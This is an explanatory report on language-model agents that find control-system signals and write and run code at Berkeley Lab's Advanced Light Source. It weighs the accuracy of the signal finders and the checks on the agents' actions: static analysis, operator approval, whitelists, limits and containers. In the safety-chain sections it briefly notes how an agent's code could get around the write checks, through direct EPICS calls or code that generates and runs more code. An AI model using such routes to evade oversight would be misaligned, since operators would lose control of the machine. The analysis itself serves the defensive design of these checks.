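Other ALS names follow different patterns. *Evaluating In-Context Learning for Advanced Light Source EPICS Process Variable Prediction* (Wu, De Chant and colleagues) gives two examples, "SR04C___SHD2___AM00" and "BRL2:Gamma:Dose:1Hour". A newcomer could guess from "Gamma" and "Dose" that the second name concerns radiation, but would need to know the local abbreviations to read the first. An operator might ask for the first as the "RBV for the 2nd SHD in sector 4", where RBV means readback value.

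*From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze et al., 2025) explains how control systems end up with such a mixture of signal names. Older names are often cryptic, fixed-length codes because of the limits of early software. Newer equipment tends to have more descriptive names, but staff rarely change the old ones because existing programs rely on them. The specialists for magnets, vacuum, rf and diagnostics also developed separate terms and left descriptions of their signals in configuration files, wikis and personal notes.

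The operator's words can be ambiguous too. "Beam size" may mean the width or the height, at any place in the ring where an instrument measures it. "ID gap" may mean the setpoint PV, which holds the gap a program has requested, or the readback PV, which holds the gap the device has reached. If a device stopped halfway through a sweep, as some did during the earlier 12-hour sweeps at the ALS, a script that recorded the setpoint would show it moving normally.

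Setting the wrong PV can lose the beam. A mistake in choosing which PV to read may only spoil a plot, but it can also lead to a wrong setting. In the insertion-device measurement, the archived gaps became the limits of the sweep, so choosing the wrong archived signal could have sent the devices to the wrong gaps.

### The first attempt

Many facilities keep a searchable database of their PVs, with a description and other details for each. The ALS team first gave a ReAct-style agent tools for querying the ALS's database. The agent could search for name patterns, filter the results by the other fields, and adjust its search based on the results.

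According to Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, this works well if the signal names are consistent and self-explanatory or the descriptions are complete and accurate, and best if both are true. At the ALS, the names were inconsistent and the descriptions were sparse and often out of date, so the agent ran many broad, overlapping queries to work out what the signals meant. The researchers call this a "shotgun" search. Answering each user query cost about $1 and took 10 to 20 seconds.

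The answers were often reasonable, but the team considered the method too inefficient and unreliable for the control room. They don't give an accuracy figure.

Preparing the insertion-device measurement by hand takes an expert several hours, so a few dollars and a minute of searching would hardly have mattered. The cost is more of a problem for everyday questions, because a control room that made 100 such queries a day would spend about $36,500 a year on finding names.

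Fixing the database instead would have meant checking 230,000 PV descriptions. At one minute each, that would have taken one person about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

### Searching the middle layer

The ALS already had a tidier list in the MATLAB Middle Layer, which its accelerator physicists use. This software groups an accelerator's main PVs by system and device under consistent names, so a physicist can write a script for a family of magnets without knowing each magnet's PV name. The ALS version covers about 10,000 PVs in six accelerator systems, including the storage ring, the booster and the transfer lines.

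The developers exported this structure into a database for the agent, with some more descriptive names. Osprey's *How to Use the Channel Finder* describes four levels: a system contains families of devices, each family has fields, and each field has a list of PV names. An agent can therefore start with a handful of systems and narrow the search at each level without interpreting the old codes.

If a query covers several unrelated things, a language model first splits it into parts. The model also looks for keywords that indicate the system and type of device. The developers have a library of worked examples, each with a query, the tool calls that answered it and the result. The software adds the examples that match the keywords to the agent's prompt, so an agent looking for position monitors in the storage ring gets different examples from one looking for magnets in the booster. The developers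 didn't have to train a model for this.

Each part of the query goes to its own ReAct-style agent, and these agents run in parallel. They have seven tools for listing the systems and the device families in each system, inspecting a family's fields, retrieving PV names with optional filters, and looking up the index numbers that accelerator physicists use for devices. None of them can run an arbitrary database query or send a command to the accelerator. Osprey's guide lists five tools for the version that other facilities can install.

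With these tools, a search for the signals in the insertion-device request could go as follows:

1. The model splits the request into the gaps of all insertion devices and the vertical beam size at Beamline 3.1.
2. From the words "ID gap", the software selects examples of searches for insertion devices in the storage ring.
3. The agent lists the accelerator systems and chooses the storage ring.
4. It lists the device families there and chooses the insertion devices.
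5. It inspects the fields and finds the requested gap and the measured gap.
6. It retrieves the PV names in both fields for every device, because the archive query needs the measured gaps and the scan has to change the requested ones.
7. The software combines these names with the one that another agent has found for the beam size.

The agent has to understand that "ID" means an insertion device, not an identification number, and that a scan needs the setpoint. It doesn't need to know the exact spelling of process variable (PV) names chosen decades ago.

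Hellert, Martino and colleagues say that in the redesigned Osprey, a facility can choose among several search methods according to the size and naming of its control system, but they report no accuracy figures.

### How often it finds the right signals

Hellert, Agladze and colleagues tested the ALS channel finder on 104 queries they had developed with 15 accelerator physicists. The queries covered all six accelerator systems. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, relatively cheap Anthropic model, the channel finder averaged 93% accuracy. Queries took seconds rather than tens of seconds, and cost a small fraction of what they had with the database agent.

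If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the channel finder got about 97 of 104 queries right. With a sample of this size, its true accuracy on similar queries could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

Many tasks need more than one lookup, and a single mistake can spoil the result. The insertion-device scan needs the measured gap, the requested gap and the beam size. If each lookup has a 93% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.93³, or about 80%. For ten lookups, it would be about 48%.

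The lookups in one task are probably not independent, though. An agent that misunderstood "ID" would likely get both gap signals wrong. The chance of three right answers would be 93% if the errors always occurred together and 79% if they never did. The 80% estimate is therefore close to the worst case, if each lookup has a 93% chance of being right. Common signals such as the beam current may be easier to find than average, and unusual ones harder.

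The physicists' involvement makes the test more convincing. Osprey's tutorial warns that developers tend to write queries that match their own picture of the database, so a channel finder can score over 95% in development and under 60% with real users. The tutorial recommends collecting queries from at least three to five operators, physicists or engineers, and the ALS team went well beyond that. However, the team doesn't say whether any of the 104 queries resembled the worked examples in the agent's prompts, which would have made the test easier.

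There is also no human score to compare with the 93%. A physicist searching by hand can choose the wrong PV too, especially in a hurry. Wu and colleagues plan to measure how well experts and non-experts do on a sample of ALS queries. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether the channel finder makes more mistakes than the people it helps.

### What the middle layer leaves out

The middle layer holds about 10,000 of the more than 230,000 PVs, or roughly 4%. These are the main signals, so they probably account for much more than 4% of operators' requests. But someone looking for the cause of an unusual fault may need a temperature or status signal outside the middle layer. The 93% accuracy doesn't apply to those queries, and Hellert, Agladze and colleagues don't report how the agent responds to them. It should say that it found nothing, but it might return the closest match.

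The agent can only return names from the middle layer, which prevents the common language-model error of inventing a plausible PV that doesn't exist. It can still choose a real PV that is wrong for the task, and the software would not detect the error. Other safeguards have the same limitation. For example, a whitelist can block writes to unlisted channels, but not a write to the wrong listed channel.

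An operator's approval is a weaker safeguard if the operator can't recognize the right name, and a person who needed help to find "SR04C___SHD2___AM00" may not notice that the agent has chosen SHD1 instead. Showing the system, family and device from the middle layer next to the PV name would probably help.

### How much depends on the model

Wu and colleagues presented a newer test at IPAC'26 in May 2026. They gave language models 101 requests from ALS experts and asked for the PV names, without any search tools or middle layer. With each request, they included the other 100 requests and their correct answers as examples. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of names, such as all six for the ion pump pressures in sector 11.

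The evaluation covered 27 models, some of which failed to return usable answers. The best, GPT-5, got 42.6% of the requests exactly right. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 37.6%, compared with 93% for the channel finder that used the same model. The requests and scoring may differ between the two tests, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the tools help, but it suggests that most of the channel finder's success comes from the middle layer and the tools rather than from the model's knowledge of accelerators.

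Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 got 37.6%, the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.2 got 30.7%, below the much older GPT-4o (33.7%). This makes sense if the missing information is specific to the facility, because a hundred examples may contain nothing that would let even a very capable model work out another device's name.

The models often came close to the correct PV names. In a comparison of the characters, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were about 80% similar to the correct names on average. But a nearly correct name is useless, because a PV name with one wrong digit either doesn't exist or belongs to another device.

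In another version of the test, the models also got an alphabetical list of the fragments that make up the correct names, such as "SR04C", "SHD2" and "AM00". The best score rose to 87.1%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70.3%. Nobody in the control room could supply such a list without already knowing the answer, so these higher scores mainly reflect the models' ability to assemble a name once they have its parts.

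Wu and colleagues also gave the models a description of the ALS naming conventions and asked them to work out which fragments occur next to each other in the names. There were 139 fragments and 178 correct pairs. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, but it found only about a third of the correct pairs, and more than 70% of the pairs it proposed were wrong. A description of the conventions is apparently a poor substitute for a list of the actual names.

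The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b, running on Berkeley Lab's servers, scored 35.6% without the fragments, only two requests behind Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that a local model might also do nearly as well as Haiku with the middle layer, which would help a facility that wants to keep its data in its own network. Wu and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### Methods for other control systems

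The middle-layer method suits the ALS because the raw signal names are poor and the facility already had a good middle layer. Hellert, Agladze and colleagues compare the method with others designed for different kinds of control systems.

| Method | Where researchers tried it | Result | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list in the prompt | UC Santa Barbara, about 300 channels | Over 90% of 30 queries exactly right | A few hundred channels, or a selection from a larger system |
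| Fixed hierarchy | Cosylab, 1,230 PVs | No accuracy figure | Large systems with strict, consistent naming |
| Structured addresses | DESY, several accelerators | 58 of 60 queries right | Large systems whose addresses have meaningful parts |
| Middle layer | ALS, about 10,000 PVs | 93% average accuracy on 104 queries | Old systems with poor names but a good middle layer |
| Shared ontology | Jefferson Lab and ALS, one beamline segment each | Correct PVs for an example query | Tools that have to work at several laboratories |

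The paper's summary gives an accuracy range of 90 to 97% for the implementations, but this covers only Santa Barbara, DESY and the ALS, because the other two have no accuracy figures. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because each group used its own queries and control system, and the differences are small for samples of this size. For example, a score of 58 out of 60 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 89% to 99%.

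#### A full list in the prompt

The free-electron laser at UC Santa Barbara has few enough channels for the model to read the whole list with every query. Many of the channel names are cryptic, so the developers paired them with descriptive ones. For example, the model is given "TerminalVoltageSetPoint" and a short description, and if it chooses that channel, ordinary software converts the name to the real address, "TMVST". Another language model generated many of the descriptive names.

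After the model chooses names, a program checks that each one is on the list. If any are not, the model gets up to two chances to correct them. A query takes two or three seconds with Claude Haiku 4.5. In an example run in Osprey's tutorial, the system answered 27 of 30 queries perfectly, two partly and one not at all.

This method needs no search tools, but the list soon becomes too long. If each entry takes about 20 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes), a list of 300 channels adds 6,000 tokens to every query. A list for the ALS middle layer would add 200,000, and one for the full control system would add 4.6 million. The developers recommend the method for up to about 1,000 channels. A larger facility can also use it for the few hundred signals operators ask about most.

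#### A fixed hierarchy

Cosylab, a company that develops control systems, designed the signal names for a new accelerator project so that people and software could interpret them. The names follow a six-level hierarchy, from the system down to a suffix that distinguishes setpoints from readbacks. At each level, the model can choose only from the options that exist there.

Osprey's tutorial demonstrates a five-level version with the question "What's the beam current?" The model chooses diagnostics, then the current transformer, the main device, the current and the readback. The resulting name is "DIAG:DCCT[MAIN]:CURRENT:RB", which is much easier to interpret than "SR01C___DCCT1_AM00".

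The six-level search takes four to six model calls whether there are 1,000 channels or 10,000, because the number of calls depends on the number of levels. But a wrong choice near the top excludes the right answer from the rest of the search. The tutorial shows a perfect score on 47 queries for an example database of 1,050 channels with tidy names. That score may be a poor guide to how well the method would work for a real control system that has grown over decades.

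#### Structured addresses

The German accelerator laboratory DESY uses a control system called DOOCS, in which an address has four parts: facility, device, location and property. For the image from a camera along the European XFEL, a 3-kilometre X-ray laser, the facility is "XFEL.DIAG", the device "CAMERA" and the property "IMAGE". An agent can build an address by listing the options for each part and combining its choices. It can also search for similar addresses first, which is faster, and build the address part by part only if none of the five closest matches fits the query.

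DESY's agent used GPT-OSS-120b and needed about eight rounds of tool calls on average. Its 58 correct answers are further evidence that an open-weight model can do this work when the names are good. Hellert, Agladze and colleagues say the method wouldn't work on the raw ALS names, which aren't consistent enough.

#### A shared ontology

All these methods depend on how one facility organizes its names, so a query written for one laboratory may fail at another. *A Core Ontology for Particle Accelerators* (Tennant, 2025) gives the example of a setpoint for a quadrupole, a magnet that focuses the beam. One facility calls it "MQD0R07.S" and another "XFEL.MAGNETS/MAGNET.ML/Q.1088.L3/CURRENT.SP". Units can differ too, as when one laboratory records a magnet's strength in tesla and another in amperes.

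An ontology is a shared, machine-readable vocabulary for types of equipment and signals and the relationships between them. It might define a quadrupole as a type of magnet and specify that a magnet can have a setpoint. Each laboratory maps its devices and PVs to these terms without renaming them.

Tennant, a physicist at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, tried this on one beamline segment at the lab's CEBAF accelerator and one at the ALS. The test request was "List the setting PVs for all magnets in this beamline." A local language model translated it into a formal query, and the same query pattern returned the correct PVs for both segments. The results included both quadrupoles and the correctors that steer the beam, because the ontology defines both as magnets.

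The experiment shows that the idea is feasible, but not how often it would find the right signals for a whole accelerator. Tennant calls the outcome "intentionally modest", and Hellert, Agladze and colleagues leave a larger test for later. Both data sets came from existing inventories and middle-layer exports, so even with the ontology, somebody has to identify each undescribed signal before anyone can map it.

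Tennant argues that middle layers are excellent for local scripts but hard to share, because their definitions are usually part of one laboratory's code. A laboratory could keep its middle layer for operations and use an ontology's shared terms to exchange data and tools. An ontology is probably worth the extra work for a project that spans many accelerators, but the benefit is less clear for the ALS alone.

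*Bridging the Gap Between Control Systems and Natural Language* (Hellert, Sulc and colleagues, 2026), which Hellert presented at IPAC'26 on 22 May, again covers the list in the prompt, the middle layer, structured addresses and the ontology. The abstract describes these approaches as "mature" but contains no new accuracy figures. It seems too early to call the ontology mature without a test on more than two short segments.

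### Improving the data or avoiding the lookup

Operators' corrections could improve the data over time. Hellert, Agladze and colleagues suggest recording where the channel finder fails and using the record to find ambiguous names and missing descriptions for staff to fix. They note that failures may be hard to trace, because a wrong PV may only become apparent several steps after the lookup.

A facility can also design its tools so that the agent has fewer signals to find. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, based on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago. They would give the agent one tool that takes an image at a specified location, rather than have it find and operate the motors, shutter and detector separately. The developer chooses the right signals once, when writing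 the tool, and can test them before an agent uses it. Direct access to individual signals would remain available for setup and diagnosis.

Tested operations could remove many opportunities for error. If one replaced two of the three lookups in a task, the chance of getting all the signals right would rise from about 80% to 93%, under the same assumptions as before. Such operations work best for tasks that people repeat, such as taking an image at a beamline. The Accelerator Assistant will still often have to find individual PVs for the rare tasks it is meant to handle.

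## Writing, approving and running code on the machine

After finding the right PVs, the Accelerator Assistant writes a program that uses them. For the insertion-device scan it wrote three programs, one of which moved magnets on a working accelerator. Automatic checks can stop a program from applying a forbidden setting, but they can't be used to judge whether a permitted setting makes sense for the experiment. That judgement depends mainly on the operator who reads the code.

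### From an outline to a short program

The original version made three language model calls for each program, as Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues describe:

1. The first call wrote an outline of what the program should achieve.
2. The second used the outline and the user's objective to write a schema, a structured description of the results the program had to return.
3. The third wrote the minimum Python needed to follow the outline and produce those results.

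The outline for the first program in the scan might have been to go through each device's archived gaps and find the extremes. The schema might have required a name, a smallest gap and a largest gap for each device. Fixing the format in advance helps because the next program needs those numbers. If the first program had returned them in a sentence, or under unexpected names, the scan script might not have found its limits.

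The developers avoided asking for the code in a single request because that can be "brittle and prone to over-design". A brittle method may work for one request and fail for a slightly different one. An over-designed program has features that nobody asked for, which is a particular problem in a control room because an operator may have to read all the code. The paper gives no failure rates for either method, so it is unclear how much the three calls helped.

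The model could write a program for the archived data without reading them. One reading a second for 24 hours gives 86,400 values for each PV, far too many for the model's input. Osprey's *Part 3*, a tutorial for the older version that uses simulated hardware, explains that the software kept the full data in memory and gave the model a description of them and instructions for accessing them from Python. Without these instructions, models frequently confused two kinds of Python notation and wrote programs that failed.

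The method has changed since the published scan. Osprey's *Python Service Overview* describes a version in which a facility could choose among several code generators, including one that used Claude Code. If a program failed, the generator received the error messages and tried again. Retrying is harmless when the program only draws a plot, but if a scan fails halfway, some devices may already have moved, and the new script has to allow for that.

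The current version has no separate code-generation stage, according to Osprey's *Python Execution Service*. The coding agent writes the program and sends it to a tool that checks and runs it. The agent may still outline its work first, but the framework no longer requires the three calls.

### Read-only and write-enabled runs

Osprey runs each program in one of two modes. Read-only mode, the default, is for analysis and plotting. Write-enabled mode lets a program change settings on the machine, and the ALS requires an operator's approval to use it.

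In a read-only run shown in the tutorial, a user asked for a plot of the last 24 hours of beam current. The model wrote 82 lines of Python, the software found no write commands in them, and the program ran in 2.5 seconds without anyone's approval. Skipping approval seems reasonable here, since the worst likely outcome is a misleading plot.

In the current version, the agent chooses the mode when it submits a program. The software checks that choice by searching the code for write commands, and it rejects a program submitted as read-only if it finds any. The search covers Osprey's own write function and also direct calls to EPICS and other control systems, because a model could otherwise use those calls to avoid Osprey's limits.

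A facility can also run the two modes in separate containers and connect them to the control system through separate gateways. Osprey's tutorial lists one network port for reading at the ALS and another for writing. If the read-only container can reach only a gateway that blocks writes, a write command that the search missed still couldn't change anything.

Operators may not see the read-only code. According to Osprey's *Human Approval*, which also describes the older version, a facility can require approval for every Python program, only for programs that write to the control system, or for none. Reviewing only the programs that write saves a lot of reading, but a mistake in a read-only program can still affect the machine. If the first program in the scan had miscalculated the largest gap, the second would have used the wrong value as one end of the sweep.

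Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc say the scan script contained the calculated gaps, so an operator could have compared them with the usual values. But Osprey's programs can also fetch earlier results while they run. The operator would then see only the name of a stored result, and couldn't tell from the code how far a device would move.

### The safety chain

In the 2026 design, a proposed program must pass five checks, which Hellert, Martino and colleagues list in this order: static analysis, operator approval, a whitelist of channels, limits for each channel, and a container with a controlled network connection.

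Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it. The software blocks patterns such as code that generates and runs more code or starts other programs, because these could hide a write command from the search. Static analysis can detect dangerous kinds of commands but not a badly designed measurement.

The operator then approves, changes or rejects the proposed action. In the older version, the operator received the code with its mode, the operations the software had detected and a list of concerns, such as "Code modifies control system setpoints". For a few direct changes made without a script, the request listed each channel and its new value. This list is much easier to check than a script, because a short loop in a script can produce hundreds of settings.

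The older version also used a language model to interpret the operator's reply to a proposed plan. "Looks good" counted as approval and "don't run this" as a refusal. But a reply like "looks good, but wait ten seconds" is neither, and a model could easily mistake it for approval. A button would be safer when the next step may move hardware.

After approval, the software refuses any write to a channel that isn't on the whitelist and checks the value of any other write against the facility's limits for that channel. Osprey's *Add a Connector* describes a database that can hold a minimum, a maximum and a largest permitted step for each channel, and can forbid writing to a channel. In one example, a motor may move between −100 and 100, but by no more than 2 at a time. The step limit applies to each change, so it would not by itself stop a script from crossing the whole range in a hundred quick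 steps.

The container isolates the program from the rest of the computer, and the program can reach the control system only through a controlled network connection. The agent never has direct access to the accelerator's network.

For a script, the last three checks overlap in time. The script is already running in its container when the software checks each write, because some values may not exist until it runs. The operator therefore approves a script before anyone knows whether all its settings are within limits.

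A single change to one channel goes through the checks in a different order. According to Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, the software first confirms that writes are switched on, then checks the limits, and then asks the operator for approval. This way, the operator doesn't have to consider a value that the software would refuse.

The current documentation also describes a time limit, ten minutes by default, after which the software stops the program. A sweep of one insertion device takes about six minutes, so it would finish in time, but the facility would have to raise the limit to run an hour-long script for all the devices. Stopping a script partway doesn't return the device to its original gap, so somebody would have to check its position and move it back.

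Hellert, Martino and colleagues designed the chain so that no single configuration mistake gives the agent unchecked access to the machine. But a facility can still remove one of the checks with a single setting, by turning off the limits, allowing unlisted channels, or letting a tool run without approval. The remaining checks can't fully replace the missing one because they stop different faults.

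They also report that every write in the insertion-device scan passed through the safety chain. The earlier paper on the scan confirms that it used static analysis, operator approval and containers. That paper mentions whitelists and configurable limits only as recent developments in Osprey, so the scan may have run under a simpler version of the chain.

### Four illustrative faults

The following faults are hypothetical. In each, a script is meant to sweep the Beamline 8.0.1 insertion device, whose gap ranges from 14 to 45 millimetres, and the facility has turned on every check.

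| Illustrative fault | Result of the automatic checks | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The script requests a gap of 12 millimetres | The value is below the minimum | The channel's limits |
| The script changes a magnet current on an unlisted channel | The channel is not permitted | The whitelist |
| The script moves a different insertion device | Everything passes | The operator |
| The script takes readings without waiting for the device to settle | Everything passes | The operator |

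#### A value outside its limit

If the facility has entered the correct minimum, the software should refuse the 12-millimetre setting even if no operator notices it. Depending on the configuration, the software can then raise an error, which would normally stop the script, or issue a warning, skip the write and continue.

Skipping is risky in a scan because the device would stay at its previous gap while the script took another five readings. If the script plotted the requested gap instead of the measured one, the graph would show those readings as the beam size at 12 millimetres. Stopping the scan at the first violation would be safer for the data.

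#### An unlisted channel

The whitelist should stop the second fault whatever value the script requests. It works best if it is short, since including every channel an agent might someday need would be convenient but would weaken the protection. The whitelist restricts only writes, so it doesn't stop a script from reading the wrong signal.

#### A permitted but wrong channel

If the channel finder returned the channel for a neighbouring device's gap by mistake, the script would pass every automatic check and change the X-rays at somebody else's beamline. That channel is also on the whitelist, and 20 millimetres is a normal gap for both devices. Osprey can check after a write that the new value took effect, but that check would also pass for the wrong device.

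The operator has to recognize a wrong channel from its name. At the channel finder's average accuracy of 93%, about seven lookups in a hundred would be wrong. Fewer than one of these would remain on average if operators caught nine out of ten, but three or four would if they caught half. The system's safety therefore depends a lot on how well operators review the code, and the ALS hasn't published a figure for that.

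#### A settling time that is too short

The fourth script starts its five readings immediately after each new setting. At a typical gap speed, a step of about a millimetre takes roughly a quarter of a second, so the device would still be moving during the first two readings, at 0 and 0.2 seconds, and these would partly reflect the previous gap. That gap is larger when the device is closing and smaller when it is opening, so the closing and opening curves could separate and look like hysteresis.

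None of the settings is dangerous, so the limits don't help. Osprey's strictest write confirmation doesn't help either, because it reads the value back within 50 to 100 milliseconds, before the device could have finished moving. The operator asked for a five-second wait in the real request, so a reviewer could check the script against the request. The problem would be harder to spot if the operator hadn't asked for a wait.

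A reviewer has to know the local channel names and understand the measurement to catch both faults. A facility could make review easier by giving the agent a tested scan function that always waits until the measured gap matches the requested one. The reviewer would still have to check the choice of device, but not the timing of every script.

### What "autonomously" means here

Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc say that the whole sequence ran "without any need for operator steering", but they say in the same paper that all machine control steps require explicit human approval. *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* also calls the run autonomous, although it describes an operator approving the plan before the agent carried it out.

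These statements are compatible if "autonomously" refers to the work between approvals. In that reading, the operator didn't have to choose the next step, repair the code or pass results from one program to another. But the agent needed the operator's permission to change anything on the machine.

One approval can cover a lot of activity. If a single script swept ten devices, an operator who approved it would authorize about 600 gap settings over an hour. The sweep would run without steering, as most measurement scripts do, including one the ALS team had earlier written to move the devices for 12 hours. The new part is that software planned the procedure and wrote the code.

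The operator made most of the scientific decisions in the original request. A person also has to decide whether this is a suitable time to move the devices, whether to let the script run, and whether to believe the result. So the assistant prepared and ran an experiment that a person had largely designed and authorized.

The AI did not choose the experiment or have free control of the accelerator, although Berkeley Lab's description of the system as "capable of autonomously conducting multi-stage physics experiments" could suggest otherwise. The lab explains further down that people can review the plans before the system interacts with the hardware. The actual rule at the ALS is stricter and requires approval for writes.

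The meaning of operator approval may change as the developers extend the system. *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* suggests repeated cycles in which an agent analyses one result and proposes the next experiment. Waiting for a person to read every script would slow such a cycle, so a facility might be tempted to approve many runs at once. Osprey's approval guide includes sample code that reduces the level of approval for operators during the day. The code is an example for developers, not the ALS's policy, but it shows that each facility can tighten or relax its approval rules.

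### The records of a run

Every run leaves log files, results saved as JSON (a structured text format), and any figures. It also leaves a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds the code and lets a person rerun it. The current version creates the notebook automatically.

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues call these records "fully reproducible". A colleague with the notebook and the saved data could repeat the analysis and should get the same plot. Repeating the scan might give a different plot, because the condition of the electron beam changes from day to day.

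Good records can also help people find faults that the reviewer missed, such as a wrong channel or too short a settling time. Someone who doubts a plot can look up which channels the script used and how long it waited. They would do this only after the script had run, and if the plot looked odd enough to check.

### The case for safe use

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues argue that their work at the ALS shows agentic AI can be used safely in high-stakes environments. They base this on the system's design, which restricts its tools, requires approval and keeps detailed records, and on a completed scan in which the system followed the safety rules that apply to operators.

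The design is sensible and follows the pattern that participants at the January 2026 workshop recommended. But one successful scan is weak evidence about rare accidents. Even a hundred scans without an accident would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an accident rate above about 3%. The ALS may have much more experience with the assistant than it has published, so publishing a count of write-enabled runs would help.

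Berkeley Lab says that running code in containers ensures that "accidental or unintended operations are prevented", but containers can't do this on their own. They restrict how a program reaches the machine, but the program could still send a command to move the wrong insertion device over a permitted connection.

Accelerators also have systems that protect the equipment and interlocks that protect people. The workshop report recommends that facilities demonstrate that both are separate from the AI. If they are, a bad script is less likely to cause physical damage, but it could still spoil a measurement or lose the beam.

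The papers on the ALS system do not report how many scripts operators have approved, changed or rejected. They also do not describe any near misses, in which a check or a person stopped a harmful action, or any test of how well operators spot faulty code. Some of this information may exist, because the older software had a place to store an operator's reason for rejecting a program.

A rejection rate would be hard to interpret by itself. If operators rejected only 1% of scripts, the code might be very good, or the operators might not be reading it carefully. Near misses would be more informative, especially if the ALS recorded which check caught each one. If the limits often stopped values that an operator had already approved, that would suggest operators were missing errors in review.

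The workshop report lists automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works, among the main risks. An operator who has approved fifty good scripts may well read the next one less carefully, so a better agent's remaining mistakes could be harder to catch. The report also calls for evidence beyond "anecdotal wins". It cites about 98% accuracy for software that scans crystals at Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron, but gives no comparable figure for people who review an agent's code.

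The ALS could measure this without a beam, even during the current shutdown. Researchers could give operators a mixture of correct scripts and scripts with planted faults, such as wrong channels and waits that are too short. They could then record how many faults the operators find, how many correct scripts they reject and how long each review takes. This would also provide the review time missing from the hundredfold comparison.

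Running the scripts on Osprey's simulated hardware would not adequately replace this test. The simulator accepts any channel name, including invented ones, so a script that moves the wrong device would appear to work. A simulation could expose such a fault before a real run only if it had the ALS's actual channels and at least a rough model of how the beam responds to them. The workshop participants recommend building such simulations, from simple versions to detailed copies of a machine, so that facilities can test an agent's actions before allowing them on real equipment.

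## Running X-ray measurements at Beamline 5.3.1

The agent at Beamline 5.3.1 combines operations that programmers have already written for the beamline and only fills in details such as the start and end of a scan. This avoids most of the need to review code that nobody has run before, which an operator in the control room may have to do. Ka Hung Chan, Yang Ha and colleagues describe the agent in *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky*. They used it for two kinds of measurement at the beamline, then tested in simulation whether one request would also work at a different beamline. In their only timed comparison, the agent prepared a measurement in about one minute, while an experienced user took about four.

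Berkeley Lab describes Beamline 5.3.1 as a testbed for developing experimental stations and beamline controls. That makes it a convenient place to try an agent, but mistakes there probably do less harm than they would at a beamline with a full schedule of visitors.

### Capabilities instead of new code

The agent uses the version of Osprey that writes a complete plan before anything runs, and each step of the plan calls a capability. Chan and colleagues give these examples:

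| Capability | Inputs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| count | Detectors, number of readings | Takes repeated readings |
| scan | Detectors, motor, start, stop, number of steps | Moves a motor in steps and takes a reading at each one |
| automatic_gisaxs_alignment | None | Aligns a thin film for surface scattering |
| xray_absorption_edges | Chemical elements | Looks up the energies at which the elements absorb strongly |
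| find_beam_center | Detector image | Finds the centre of the beam on the detector |
| horizontal_line_cut | Image, centre, width | Extracts the intensity along a horizontal line |

Each capability consists of a description for the language model and ordinary code, called the backend, that carries out the operation on the local hardware. The description covers the operation, its inputs and the values it permits. If a user types "move the sample up by 1 mm", the model picks the capability and the distance, and the backend supplies the motor name, direction and units. The agent therefore has little need to search for PV names, which is one of the main sources of error in control-room tasks.

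The plans are also easier to review. A scan at the beamline is specified by some detectors, a motor, two end points and a number of steps, so a reviewer has only a few values to check. By contrast, plotting a day of beam current in Osprey's control-room tutorial took 82 lines of Python. The model can still choose the wrong motor or a useless range.

Chan and colleagues built the agent partly because graphical interfaces offer only predefined routines, but the agent is also restricted to predefined operations. It can choose their parameter values and put them in an order that nobody programmed, which is probably enough for many experiments. A visitor who wants something these operations can't do, such as moving the sample in a new way during an exposure, still needs a programmer.

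Once the user approves a plan, its hardware steps go to the Bluesky Queue Server. Bluesky is open-source Python software for running experiments, in which a "plan" is a procedure such as a scan. According to Bluesky's *Introduction*, users can add to, edit and reorder the server's list of plans, and can pause or abort a plan that is running. When a queued plan has passed the server's checks and its turn comes, Bluesky, not the agent, sends the commands to the motors and detectors through EPICS.

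The server runs separately from the agent and the interface, so either can crash and restart without interrupting a measurement. Closing the chat does not stop the scan either.

Chan and colleagues call the execution deterministic, which is true of an approved plan because it runs as written. The language model may still write a different plan the next time somebody types the same request.

According to Bluesky, the Queue Server also accepts uploaded Python scripts, which can define new plans or change existing ones. None of the capabilities in the table uses this feature, so the agent's tools, not the server, limit it to predefined operations. A facility could add a second barrier by blocking the agent's uploads and restricting it to a short list of plans and devices. Bluesky's *Features and Configuration* explains how staff can set up such lists for different groups of users. Chan and colleagues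 don't report which permissions their agent has.

### Finch and the user's approval

Users work with the agent through Finch, a web interface that the ALS is still developing. Finch shows the state of the beam, live detector images, the sample's position and the queue, next to a panel for typing requests to the agent. Buttons are quicker for nudging a motor or checking an image, so Chan and colleagues use Finch's graphical interface for those jobs and the agent for procedures with several steps.

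Developers can reuse Finch's components at other beamlines. In *Maintainable web interfaces at beamlines*, De Leon, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) expect browser-based controls to become standard at all new beamlines after the ALS upgrade. If that happens, adding the agent's panel elsewhere should take little work, although developers would still have to write and test the backends for each beamline.

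Finch displays the agent's plan with all its values, and the user can change, approve or reject it. Chan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether approval is required. In their summary, they describe a system that requires it before anything runs, but in their section on safety they write only that execution "can require" it. In both measurements at the beamline, the agent presented its values for confirmation. A facility that copied the design would need to make sure users couldn't turn off the approval step.

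The reviewer here is a visiting scientist who knows the sample and the method but perhaps not this beamline, whereas a control-room operator knows the accelerator. The capabilities suit a visiting scientist, because someone who understands surface scattering can judge a scan from 0.25 to 0.55 degrees without knowing which motor turns the sample. But that person might not notice that the agent had chosen the wrong detector.

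Other limits apply regardless of what the agent proposes and the user approves. EPICS and the Queue Server restrict each motor and the X-ray energy to permitted ranges. The motor controllers have their own limits, and hard stops physically prevent the motors from moving too far.

### Incomplete and impossible requests

The agent is supposed to catch some incomplete or impossible requests before it makes a plan. If a user asks for a scan without naming an element or a range, it asks for the missing information. If the beamline can't do what the user wants, it explains why and may suggest an alternative.

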